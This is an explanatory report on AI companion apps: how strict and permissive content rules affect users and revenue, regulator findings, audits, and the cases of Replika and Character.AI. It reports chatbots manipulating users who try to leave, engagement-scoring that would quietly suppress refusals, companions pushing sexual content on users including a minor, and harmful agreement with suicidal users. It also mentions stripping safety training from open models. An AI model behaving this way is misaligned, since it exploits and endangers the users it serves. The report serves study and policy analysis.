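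Small developers told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they were gaining users from Character.AI. Some were teenagers whom Character.AI had barred from open-ended chat, so they had to go elsewhere regardless of what they thought of its filters.

Refusals are also only one of many reasons to leave an app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined Google Play reviews in which users complained about crashes, misleading features and costs, and companions that forgot what they had been told. One user of the app HiWaifu wrote, "It forgets my whole persona's details". For someone who has spent weeks developing a story, losing those details may be as disruptive as a refusal.

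*Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) covers a wider range of apps. Among reviews that discussed content policy, 55% were dissatisfied and 28% were positive, while 6% said the filters blocked too little. Among reviews that discussed the AI's performance, about 18% reported problems such as poor memory, inaccurate answers and slow replies. These percentages are within each topic, so they don't show that filters drive away more users than bad memory does. People may also mention a filter mainly when it gets in their way.

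Users of general assistants in the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey most wanted image and video generation (15.7%), long-term memory (11.9%), better accuracy (8.8%) and web access with citations (8.2%). Many found filters frustrating, but fewer restrictions was not among the top four requests. A strict app with a good memory could therefore compete with a permissive one that often forgets earlier parts of the story.

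### Paying for fewer refusals

Some people pay for looser rules by buying subscriptions that unlock explicit content. But these subscriptions often include unlimited messages too, so their sales don't show how much customers would pay for looser rules alone. Seewa AI and HereHaven charge for more or longer messages instead.

Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs AICHIKI, thought safety rules cost money. "If you just look for money, then you drop all guardrails," he told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. He also believed stronger age verification would drive users away. He knows the business, but he offered no figures, and users who object to showing identity documents might not mind refusals.

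A convincing test would randomly assign new users to a strict or a permissive version of the same app, with the same model and prices, and compare how many subscribed. Companion firms are well placed to do this. Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, has published similar experiments, although it was testing ways to increase engagement.

### Chai's experiments

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on an early version of Chai's chatbot, which ran on a model that is tiny by current standards. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. A second model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one.

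The scoring model learned from past conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep chatting after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one, and a third combined the two predictions. Chai randomly assigned new users to a chatbot that used one of these versions or to the same chatbot without scoring, and followed them for 30 days.

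| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. Irvine and colleagues don't give the starting rate, so a 30% improvement could mean that 13 users in 100 returned instead of 10. In other tests, scoring increased conversation length by up to 70%.

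The version that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. A firm that sells monthly subscriptions may therefore profit more from replies that satisfy users than from replies that prolong each conversation.

None of these tests changed the refusal rules, but scoring replies could still make an app refuse less often. If users tend to stop chatting after a refusal, the scoring model will learn to give refusals low scores. Then, when one of the four possible replies is a refusal and the other three go along with the request, the app will usually show one of those three.

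### Making it harder to say goodbye

Some engagement tactics are unrelated to refusals. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each app. In each one, it chatted with a companion for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

The researchers looked for replies that pressured the user to stay, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or acting as if the user needed permission to leave.

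| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's widely quoted figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to about 31%. Flourish's result also shows that a companion chatbot can simply say goodbye.

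De Freitas and colleagues built a chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Participants then sent a farewell and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. All five kept people chatting longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye, which is the source of the claim that manipulation increases engagement by up to 14 times. The difference in time was proportionally smaller, at 98 seconds compared with 16.

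Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and some of the other replies made people angry enough to argue. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message, and in about 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

Users may punish a firm for some of these tactics. In another experiment, people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 when the companion begged the user to stay, and 74 when it grabbed the user's arm. After "one more thing" it was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply. The tactic that worked best therefore didn't detectably make people more likely to say they would quit, so a firm can't rely on complaints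 to learn when it has gone too far.

An app can put more pressure on users to stay without changing its refusal rules. It could decline every explicit request and still plead with a teenager who is trying to go to bed. Rules on what a chatbot must refuse would not solve that problem, and an app that loosened its rules on sexual role-play might still let users leave without pressure.

### What users want later

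Heavy use is also hard to interpret. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* cites estimates that US visitors to Character.AI's website came 26 times a month and stayed for 18 minutes each time, while ChatGPT's came 13 times and stayed for six, so Character.AI's visitors spent about six times as long on the site per month. Some teenagers were distressed when Character.AI cut off their access, which could mean they had lost something valuable, become dependent on it, or both. A 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that 17% of young British adults had felt dependent on an AI companion.

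Pasch's votes cover a single reply, Kireyev's logs cover one further message, and Chai's experiments cover 30 days. None of them measured users' wellbeing, so they can't show whether people who choose a more permissive chatbot are later glad they did.

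## How do companion apps differ in what they allow?

Companion apps differ widely in how much sexual content they allow. They differ much less in their age checks, which were weak almost everywhere in 2025. An app with strict rules on sexual content can still respond badly to a suicidal user.

### Written rules

The table compares six services. Four of them answered questions from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, about the period from July to September 2025, and their answers appear in its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The other two rows come from JanitorAI's *Characters & Personas* and the Storychat (2026) user guide.

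| Service | Sexual content | Self-harm | Age check | Control over characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Filters it for everyone, more tightly for under-18s | Refers users to help if a message contains listed terms | Self-declared in 2025, stronger since | Moderators and filters, with fewer characters for under-18s |
| Storychat | Allows suggestive scenes, on the website only | Shows crisis resources | Self-declared | Firm hides or removes characters by category |
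| Nomi | Allows it | Relies mainly on the model's training | Self-declared | Users can't share characters |
| Chai | Allows it, with an off switch | A second model answers flagged messages | Self-declared | Software hides flagged characters from the public feed |
| JanitorAI | Allows it between adult characters | Allows it as a theme but bans encouragement | Adults only, with bans for suspected minors | Moderators remove characters and close accounts |
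| Chub AI | Allows it, with an off switch | Has no rule | Self-declared | No dedicated moderators |

A service that permits explicit stories can be very strict about other content. An earlier version of JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines* banned all characters under 18, even in wholesome stories, with punishment depending on severity. JanitorAI now immediately and permanently closes the account of anyone who plays an under-18 persona. It also bans sexual content between blood relatives, and its *Image Guidelines FAQ* requires characters with breasts to cover their nipples. The older *Content Guidelines* were looser about self-harm, letting characters harm themselves if the creator added a tag and a warning and didn't glamorise it.

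Companion apps' content rules mostly govern what users publish. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary* covers characters, personas, comments and public chats, among other things, but doesn't mention private chats, where most role-play happens.

Written policies can also look more alike than the systems behind them. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared six romantic AI platforms, all of which promised to protect minors and act against unlawful content. It found that the Chinese platforms checked users' real names to find likely children and restricted their accounts, while the English-language ones offered little beyond a stated minimum age. Only Maoxiang said who might review content.

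### "Uncensored" as a selling point

Some firms' main selling point is their lack of rules. Muah.AI offers "uncensored" chats with a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend, according to eSafety's *Muah.AI* guide. *AI Chat With No Filter*, a sales page aimed at people looking for an alternative to Character.AI, advertises chat with no classifier, blocked-word list or other safety layer between the model and the user.

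Even if a promise of "no filter" is true, it covers only filtering. The model still has whatever refusals its developers trained into it, so a firm could honestly advertise a chatbot this way even if it declines many requests.

Apps described as "uncensored" may still restrict some content. eSafety's *Chai AI* guide calls Chai "uncensored" and warns that sexual and violent themes may appear unprompted. Yet Chai told the regulator that it uses a "family friendly score" to reduce pornographic replies, and that a separate model takes over when a user asks for child abuse material. "Uncensored" usually means that an app permits sex between adults, but doesn't reliably indicate what else it allows.

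Kindroid's marketing depends on where a customer finds it. According to AppleVis' *Kindroid* entry, the app's developers favour unfiltered AI and compare restricting a model's vocabulary to a lobotomy. A VideoSDK directory entry likewise describes the model as "neutrally aligned and unfiltered". Kindroid's App Store listing, however, offers "a virtual friend, a confidant, a mentor" and emphasises memory and video calls much more than freedom. The app is rated 18+ there, and one reviewer reported testing its boundaries and finding none apart from a lack of nudity.

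Firms can also charge for permissiveness. Android Authority's *Does Character.ai allow NSFW content?* (2026) reports that Character.AI doesn't allow NSFW ("not safe for work") content and that readers should expect to pay for an alternative that does.

### One firm, several thresholds

Storychat's mobile apps are stricter than its website. Its content filter is on by default, and users can't turn it off in the iPhone or Android app. On the website, adults can turn it off by confirming that they are over 18, which Storychat describes as a self-declaration. The difference is fairly small, because even with the filter off, the website allows only suggestive dialogue, romantic scenes and similar content. Storychat bans detailed sexual activity everywhere.

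AirDroid's *Is Kuro AI Safe for Kids?* (2026) reports that Kuro AI's free version avoids explicit content and its paid plans include it. Users install Kuro from a browser, so it doesn't need an app store. AirDroid sells parental-control software and has a reason to emphasise the danger, but other apps have similar pricing. Of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried, five sold chats labelled "spicy" or "NSFW".

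What an app allows can also depend on the user's country. Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked all explicit characters for Australians from July 2025. Australians who searched for some of these characters saw a message that the law restricted the content in their country, followed by "Please use a VPN". A VPN can get around such a block by making a user appear to be in another country.

Character.AI, Replika, Talkie and PolyBuzz all had a 17+ rating on Apple's store and a "Teen" rating on Google's when Brigham and colleagues collected their data, so store ratings don't show how these apps differ in what they allow. Anyone comparing apps has to specify the version, the subscription and the country, because a test of the free iPhone app could make a firm look strict even if most of its income comes from explicit chats on its website.

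### What four firms told the Australian regulator

On 16 October 2025, eSafety formally required Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI to describe their safeguards. It published their answers without testing them, so they are best read as what each firm was willing to tell a regulator in writing.

| July–September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | None |
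| Checks on users' messages | All models | Some models | Some models | Blocked words for child abuse material, on some models |
| Checks on replies | All relevant models | All models it hosted itself | Some models | None |
| Referred users to help over self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |

Character.AI had far more safeguards than the other three companies. Its 37 staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, though eSafety considered this a limited number for so many users. It was the most popular of the four with Australian children. Among those aged 10 to 17, 5% had used it, compared with 1% for Chai and less than 0.5% for each of the other two.

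None of the four had a robust age check. They relied on app store ratings, users' stated ages or both. Chai did nothing when it found users below its minimum age, while the others banned or suspended them. Nomi's penalty for repeatedly requesting child abuse material was a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inadequate. Character.AI didn't ban users for requesting new material of this kind, although it did act when the material appeared in the chatbot's replies.

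Some of the answers are hard to interpret. Chai said that its second model gave "resources and de-escalation for self-harm", but eSafety concluded that Chai didn't direct users to help. Chai was still introducing a system for redirecting messages about self-harm, so the two statements may describe different times. eSafety also contradicts itself about Nomi, saying in one place that 17% of its models lacked a check for self-harm in replies and in another that only 17% had one. Nomi's percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so it probably used about six models, and 17% would be one model.

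The number of user reports also isn't a reliable measure of how pornographic an app is. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography in the three months, Chai confirmed 504 and Nomi received none. But Character.AI has more users than the others, and its ban on pornography gives them more reason to report it. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography.

The firms responded to the regulator's attention in different ways. Chub AI blocked all of Australia on 1 October 2025. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, according to eSafety's *Character.AI* guide. It then introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026. Chai had stopped offering free chats in Australia by March 2026. Nomi added a hidden instruction telling every companion to refuse child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm.

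### What researchers found when they used the apps

Two audits published in 2026 looked at apps as a new user would see them. Brigham and colleagues chose 30 apps: the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from everything below that. In December 2025, one researcher signed up for each app and sent the same nine messages, taken from real conversations with chatbots. The messages began with "Hi" and included "Tell me something sexy".

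Only Chai sent a sexually explicit message. On Android, it sent one after the researcher asked for something sexy. On an iPhone, it tried to send one straight after "Hi", with a companion the researcher hadn't given any sexual traits, and then asked the user to confirm their age. The other apps were less explicit than their advertising might suggest, but the researcher didn't pay for anything. Two apps also showed nude companions without being asked.

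Some of the audited apps also allow behavior that harms people who don't use them. Fourteen of the apps let users base a companion on a photograph. Five of those also let users control the companion's body, for example by putting it in revealing clothes or making "spicy" images, so a user could make sexual pictures of a real person.

*Playing Games with My Heart* covered fewer apps in more depth. The researchers listed over 130 apps and picked the five with the most users among those that focus on relationships and let users customise their companions. In November 2025, they recorded themselves signing up to each app, using its free features, and then paying for a subscription. Two people independently reviewed all the recordings except the sign-ups, noting manipulative design, sexual content and other features.

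| App | Instances of erotic or objectifying content |
|---|---|
| Linky | 24 |
| Paradot | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 2 |
| Nomi | 2 |
| Replika | 0 |

Linky showed sexualised women on its opening screen and delivered messages offering nudes, though the researchers couldn't always tell whether a person or a chatbot had written them. The researchers had registered as a man looking for women, and other choices might have produced different results.

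These counts measure what an app displays, not what it refuses. Nomi scored only two, yet eSafety's *Nomi.AI* guide says it allows all types of conversation, including sexual and violent ones. Nomi seems to allow explicit scenes when users ask for them, but users who don't want them may never see one. Strictness also varies by topic, which a single ranking would hide. HiWaifu let users make a character introduced as their mother more flirtatious, which JanitorAI's rules on family content would forbid.

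*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested how apps respond to a suicidal user, which neither audit did. It used invented users, including a 13-year-old girl and a 68-year-old widow, at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide and planning it. They talked to Replika and three Character.AI characters (a therapist, a friend and a bully). The researchers counted "red flags", or harmful behaviours, in each conversation.

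The companions averaged 11.2 red flags when the widow was thinking about suicide and 29.2 when she was planning it. The average for four general assistants, including Claude and GPT-5.5, rose only from 6.8 to 7.7. Across all the invented users, the Character.AI friend averaged about 21 red flags at the planning stage, no better than the bully's 20.

A friendly character can do harm by agreeing too readily. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) put nine invented users through 25 scenarios on Character.AI and judged 35.7% of the chatbot's replies harmful. The rate was 60.3% when the chatbot supported and mirrored a user who intended to do something dangerous. Character.AI had the strictest filter on sexual content and the largest safety team of the four firms that answered eSafety, but neither seems to have solved this problem.

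### Why permissiveness is cheap to offer

A new firm can download a permissive model instead of training its own. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies instead of refusing, then share the altered version.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories linked to the removal of safety guardrails on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Only 3,471 held original uncensored models, while 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on cheaper machines. The rest were mixtures of models or training data. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 1,643 applications used or recommended an uncensored model.

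According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The paper defines "uncensored" broadly enough to include Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model released by its own developer and the most downloaded model on the paper's list. These counts don't show how many of the models power companion apps, since people also want them for writing, research and crime.

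Chub AI told eSafety that volunteers had adapted and shared every model it used, and that it had trained 56% of them further. It had no safety staff and didn't check replies, so it may have spent very little beyond the cost of running the models. But a firm can use open models and still restrict what users get. About 15% of Character.AI's models also came from volunteers, and Character.AI put filters around them.

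Some services, such as OpenCharacter, let users choose the model. According to a blog post by Corenexis, JanitorAI can send a user's messages to an outside model through the user's own account. The post says that whether explicit content is allowed then depends on the model, since OpenAI's may block it and a custom one may not. A site that works this way can moderate its public characters strictly and still offer very permissive private chats. It also avoids paying for the computing.

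Commercial model suppliers limit what companion apps can allow. A 2024 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* told developers not to build sexually explicit or suggestive tools that might be inappropriate for minors. A later version prohibits using OpenAI's services to expose minors to sexual or violent content, or to graphic self-harm. Firms that depend on OpenAI's models have to take these rules seriously, but losing access would matter much less to a firm that could quickly switch to a downloaded model.

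The low cost of offering explicit chat probably also limits what firms can charge for permissiveness alone. If any newcomer can offer it, an established app needs something harder to copy, such as a good memory or a large library of characters. That may be why Kindroid writes so much about memory and calls in its store listing.

### Convergence or segmentation?

In 2025 and 2026, the market looked segmented by how much sexual content each app allowed. Character.AI filtered it, Storychat allowed suggestive scenes, and Chai and Nomi allowed much more. Character.AI was the strictest of the four and also the most popular with Australian children, so permissive rivals hadn't taken the whole market.

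The firms differed much less on age checks. All four that answered eSafety used methods a child could easily get past. This could be the result of a race to the bottom, but the four firms may also never have built proper checks. At least two firms, JanitorAI and Nomi, tightened their rules on child characters, as we would expect where the legal risk is large and few customers would pay for looser rules.

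None of this rules out a race, because a market halfway through one would also contain both strict and permissive apps. The two audits can't be combined to show a trend, because they took place a month apart, had only Replika and Linky in common, and measured different things. Brigham and colleagues call for repeated audits for this reason.

A useful survey would send the same requests to the same apps every month and report sexual content and self-harm separately. It would test free and paid accounts, both on the website and in the app-store version. It would also keep records of apps that close, because if strict apps that went bankrupt disappeared from the data, the market would look as if it had always been permissive.

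Testers would need to repeat each request many times, because a chatbot's replies to the same message vary. If an app allows a scene half the time, 20 attempts would usually give a rate within about 22 percentage points of the true one, and 100 attempts would narrow that to about 10. Someone who tested an app each month with only a handful of messages could easily mistake chance variation for a change of policy.

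The researchers would also need to know when each firm changed its model and how much its user numbers and revenue rose or fell. They could then compare strict apps whose close competitor has just loosened its rules with apps whose users have little interest in that competitor. This would help separate the effect of competition from the effect of a new open model's release.

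## What happened to Replika and Character.AI when they tightened their rules?

Replika and Character.AI each tightened their rules when their rivals were not required to. These changes work as natural experiments because outsiders can compare each firm before and after. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and restored it for existing users seven weeks later. Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025, kept that rule, and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

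What happened to Replika and Character.AI is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than it first appears. Replika backed down but kept the strict rule for new users. Character.AI failed after it shut teenagers out, but it had been spending far more than it earned long before that.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

Luka, the American company behind Replika, offers basic conversation for free and sells subscriptions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year and $299.99 for a lifetime subscription. Subscribers could make their companion a partner or spouse and exchange sexual messages with it. About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

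On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave Luka, Replika's developer, 20 days to meet its requirements and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country, without warning its users. Chatbots that had previously engaged with sexual messages now replied to them with "let's change the subject".

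The order covered one country and focused on children. Luka applied the change to adults everywhere, perhaps because it couldn't reliably tell who was an adult. Users on Reddit and Discord wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users return to the earlier version of their companion, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

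The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no working age check in early 2023, even though it claimed to exclude minors. The fine penalized these failures and wasn't a ruling against adults' erotic role-play with their companions.

### What users wrote on Reddit

De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. They used one language model to classify the posts as positive, negative or neutral, and another to label emotions such as anger and sadness.

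| | 1 January–2 February | 3–28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The number of positive posts rose too, but many of the "joyful" ones were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting around the filter. Negative posts remained an unusually large share of the total almost every day until the end of February.

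Posts in a community can become more negative for other reasons, so the researchers made two comparisons. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023, but fell by one point after the same date in 2022. It fell by four points after Replika introduced a feature called "Ask Replika" in June 2023. The time of year and app updates in general therefore cannot easily explain the 11-point rise.

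The researchers also read samples of the posts, because software can misclassify a general complaint as grief. Of 100 posts that the model labelled sad, 65 expressed sadness explicitly, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. In another sample of 100 posts about serious mental health effects, 32 attributed the person's struggles to the changes.

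The refund figures come closest to measuring lost income, but they are still far from doing so. A post that mentions a refund may be a request, advice to other users or a complaint about being refused one. De Freitas and colleagues put Replika's active users at 2.5 million, so even if a different person wrote each of the 321 posts, the posters would be about one in 7,800 users. People who post about an app are also likely to be the ones who care about it most. The study has no data on cancellations or revenue, and its posts stop more than three weeks before Luka restored the feature, so they can't show whether the restoration brought any users back.

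### Losing a feature or losing a companion

Some of this anger may have been about the change itself rather than the stricter rules. If so, a firm that had always been strict would not face the same reaction.

Replika's users were unusually attached to the product. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 of them, who rated their relationship with Replika above the one with a close friend and below only the one with a close family member. Another 120 users rated, out of 100, how much they would mourn the permanent loss of various things. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both groups came from the app's online communities, so the results probably overstate how attached the typical user was.

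The researchers then asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows how strongly participants said they would mourn.

| | Can't go back | Can go back |
|---|---|---|
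| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning among people whose companion had turned cold, but they still mourned far more than people whose companion had not changed. It slightly increased mourning in the unchanged group, possibly because it made them suspect a change.

Even an improvement could upset people. In a similar experiment with 302 users, the average mourning score was 14 when the companion stayed the same and 21 when it became better at understanding language. It rose to 40 when the companion could also talk to thousands of other people and be in love with hundreds of them.

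These updates were imagined, and a cold companion isn't the same as one that refuses a sexual scene. Still, the results help explain the strong reaction in February 2023. Luka changed existing partners' behavior overnight, and people who had paid for an intimate relationship felt rejected by their partners. A further experiment found that feeling they had lost the original companion hurt subscribers more, so a firm that tightens its rules abruptly is likely to upset its paying customers.

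### Why only existing users got it back

In March 2023, Luka restored erotic role-play for existing users but not for new ones, which suggests that competing with permissive rivals was not its main reason. Looser rules mainly attract new users, who have no companion to lose, so a company trying to compete would probably have restored the feature for them too.

Luka restored the feature only for existing users, who were already attached and had often paid in advance. That looks more like settling a dispute with customers than matching a competitor. Fear of the regulator could also explain why Luka excluded new users, since they would have included more people whose ages it hadn't checked under its new system. Luka could have had both motives, and it may also have worried that its existing subscribers would leave for a permissive rival.

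Permissive rules also caused problems. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined complaints in reviews of Replika, and 23 of them, or 2.9%, concerned inappropriate role-play. One reviewer reported that the companion kept sexualising them after they had mentioned being a minor. Another described being pushed towards a "$110 subscription to view its nudes" before even being greeted. Because the study selected reviews about harassment, it can't show whether permissiveness lost Replika more users than it gained, but the app was forcing sexual content on some users.

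Replika's chatbot sometimes made unwanted sexual advances to users. After the company tightened its rules, the chatbot refused sexual content even to users who wanted it. Leaving sexual content off until an adult asked for it would have served both groups better.

### Character.AI's filter

Character.AI began filtering sexual content soon after its public launch in 2022. Users responded with online petitions asking the company to remove the filter or make it optional, but it kept the filter.

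Character.AI kept growing despite its filter. By December 2024, De Freitas and colleagues cited 28 million active users for the app, compared with 4 million for Chai, which allowed sexual content, and 2.5 million for Replika. Some Character.AI users were presumably getting around the filter, and many more came for the characters or because the app was free. But they knew when they joined, or soon found out, what it refused. Most had never had a companion there that behaved differently, so the filter frustrated them but didn't take away something they were used to.

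How much strict rules hurt a companion chatbot firm seems to depend partly on when it introduces them. Character.AI grew very large with a filter in place, but Replika's users revolted within days when Luka added one to relationships that already existed.

### The ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, facing lawsuits over harm to children, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). The deadline was 25 November. Until then, the company would limit how long they could chat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025).

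Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected to lose users. "Some users will churn," he said, according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*. Coinlive also describes people deleting their accounts in protest, but it isn't a strong source. It puts the app's audience at more than 28 million, while Anand was saying at the time that the app had about 20 million monthly users, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. He also said that fewer than 10% of them reported being under 18.

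Ten per cent of 20 million is 2 million, but the number of children who lost access could be quite different. Until shortly before the announcement, the company hadn't verified ages at sign-up, so many children may have registered as adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes early questions about how the checks would work. In a January 2026 complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that the ban applied only to people who reported being under 18. If so, teenagers who had lied about their age could have kept chatting, and the company would have lost fewer users than its announcement implied. Later checks probably caught more of these teenagers.

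Replika had withdrawn something that adults were paying for, while Character.AI's ban removed users who had little money of their own and whose presence exposed it to lawsuits. A firm can usually afford to lose such users more easily, and Character.AI didn't reverse the ban even when it was running out of cash.

### The revolt of 2026

Adults had their own complaints the following year. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described users as more uniformly upset than any group its author had seen. ("Enshittification" is a popular term for a service getting worse as its owner squeezes more money out of it.) Users had set up several Reddit communities to protest the changes or look for other apps.

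Character.AI had given its users a lot to object to. It had added advertisements, tightened usage limits for people who didn't pay, promoted a video feature over ordinary chat, introduced new filters and started intrusive age checks. It had also replaced several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. One user said the new model felt "lobotomized" and tended to narrate the action without taking much part in the dialogue. A thread in which staff asked for feedback on it drew 1,000 comments, nearly all negative.

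This makes 2026 a poor natural experiment on the effects of stricter rules. Users could have left that year because of a filter, a face scan, a dull model or an advertisement during a romantic scene. The complaints about PipSqueak 2 show how easily people could confuse these causes. A user who finds a character bland may blame the filter when the company has switched to a cheaper model.

### What the bankruptcy papers show

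On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if no buyer wanted to run it.

Character.AI's new chief executive, Colin Adams, set out its finances in a sworn declaration (case 26-11603, document 18). *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the declaration. Adams's figures are more useful than his reasons, because he also works for the firm that was to be the company's financial adviser, and a declaration of this kind is partly an argument for letting a sale go ahead.

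Subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million a month in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising brought in about $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full month, and $2.5 million in August 2026. The company was still losing $8–9 million a month, and computing made up about 45% of its costs.

Based on these numbers, costs in August 2026 were roughly $13.3–14.3 million, the sum of $5.3 million in revenue and a loss of $8–9 million. Bot Mutiny adds that salaries and benefits came to $19.7 million from January to August, or about $2.5 million a month.

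| August 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Advertising | 2.5 |
| **Total revenue** | **5.3** |
| Computing, at 45% of costs | 6.0–6.4 |
| Salaries and benefits (eight-month average) | 2.5 |
| Everything else, including lawyers and marketing | 4.9–5.4 |
| **Operating loss** | **8–9** |

The estimate for computing is plausible, because the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year, or about $7 million a month. Computing alone therefore cost more than the app earned.

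### Did strictness drive away paying users?

If it had, subscription revenue should have fallen after the ban and the new filters. Instead, revenue reached $2.8 million in August 2026, nine months after the ban took effect, the company's highest monthly figure on record.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the story, but it has gaps. Adams gave figures for two months, 31 months apart, so subscriptions could have dropped in the winter of 2025 and then recovered. He credited the growth to "increased marketing and other efforts", so the company spent money to get it. Tighter limits on free use may also have pushed some people into paying even as they complained about the limits. The figures also don't show how many more people might have subscribed to an app with looser rules.

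PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. Even at its August rate, Character.AI would have earned only about $16 million in a quarter from all sources. Because the market was growing, Character.AI could have been losing market share to rivals while its own revenue rose.

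User numbers seem to tell a gloomier story than revenue, but they may not measure the same thing.

| Date | Count | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 28 million active users | De Freitas and colleagues |
| October 2025 | About 20 million monthly users | Anand |
| October 2026 | About 12 million active monthly users | Adams |
| October 2026 | About 163 million current and past users | Another court filing |

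If the figures are taken at face value, the app lost 8 million monthly users in the year after Anand announced the ban. But companies define an "active" user in different ways, and a chief executive has more reason to choose a generous definition when the app is popular than when it is bankrupt. Adams also referred to "tens of millions" of users, which Rijo points out can't be the same measure as 12 million a month. Adams said active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the app, but didn't say whether he measured this before or after the teenagers left.

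### Lost teenagers

Teenagers probably account for little of the company's losses, even if they account for much of the fall in users. In August 2026, the company earned about 44 cents per monthly user and spent 50 to 54 cents on computing for each. If 2 million teenagers had been typical users, losing them would have cut monthly revenue by about $0.9 million and computing costs by slightly more.

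The result is much the same if the ban caused the entire apparent fall of 8 million users. Each month, those users would have brought in about $3.5 million, less than half of the operating loss, and cost at least $4 million in computing.

Teenagers weren't typical users. They may have chatted for longer and paid less, in which case the ban saved the company money. But they may also have created characters that adults enjoyed, or gone on to subscribe as adults. The ban could also have made the company less attractive to investors, who pay for future growth. But if the average user costs more to serve than they bring in, a firm can't fix its finances by adding users.

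### The cost of computing

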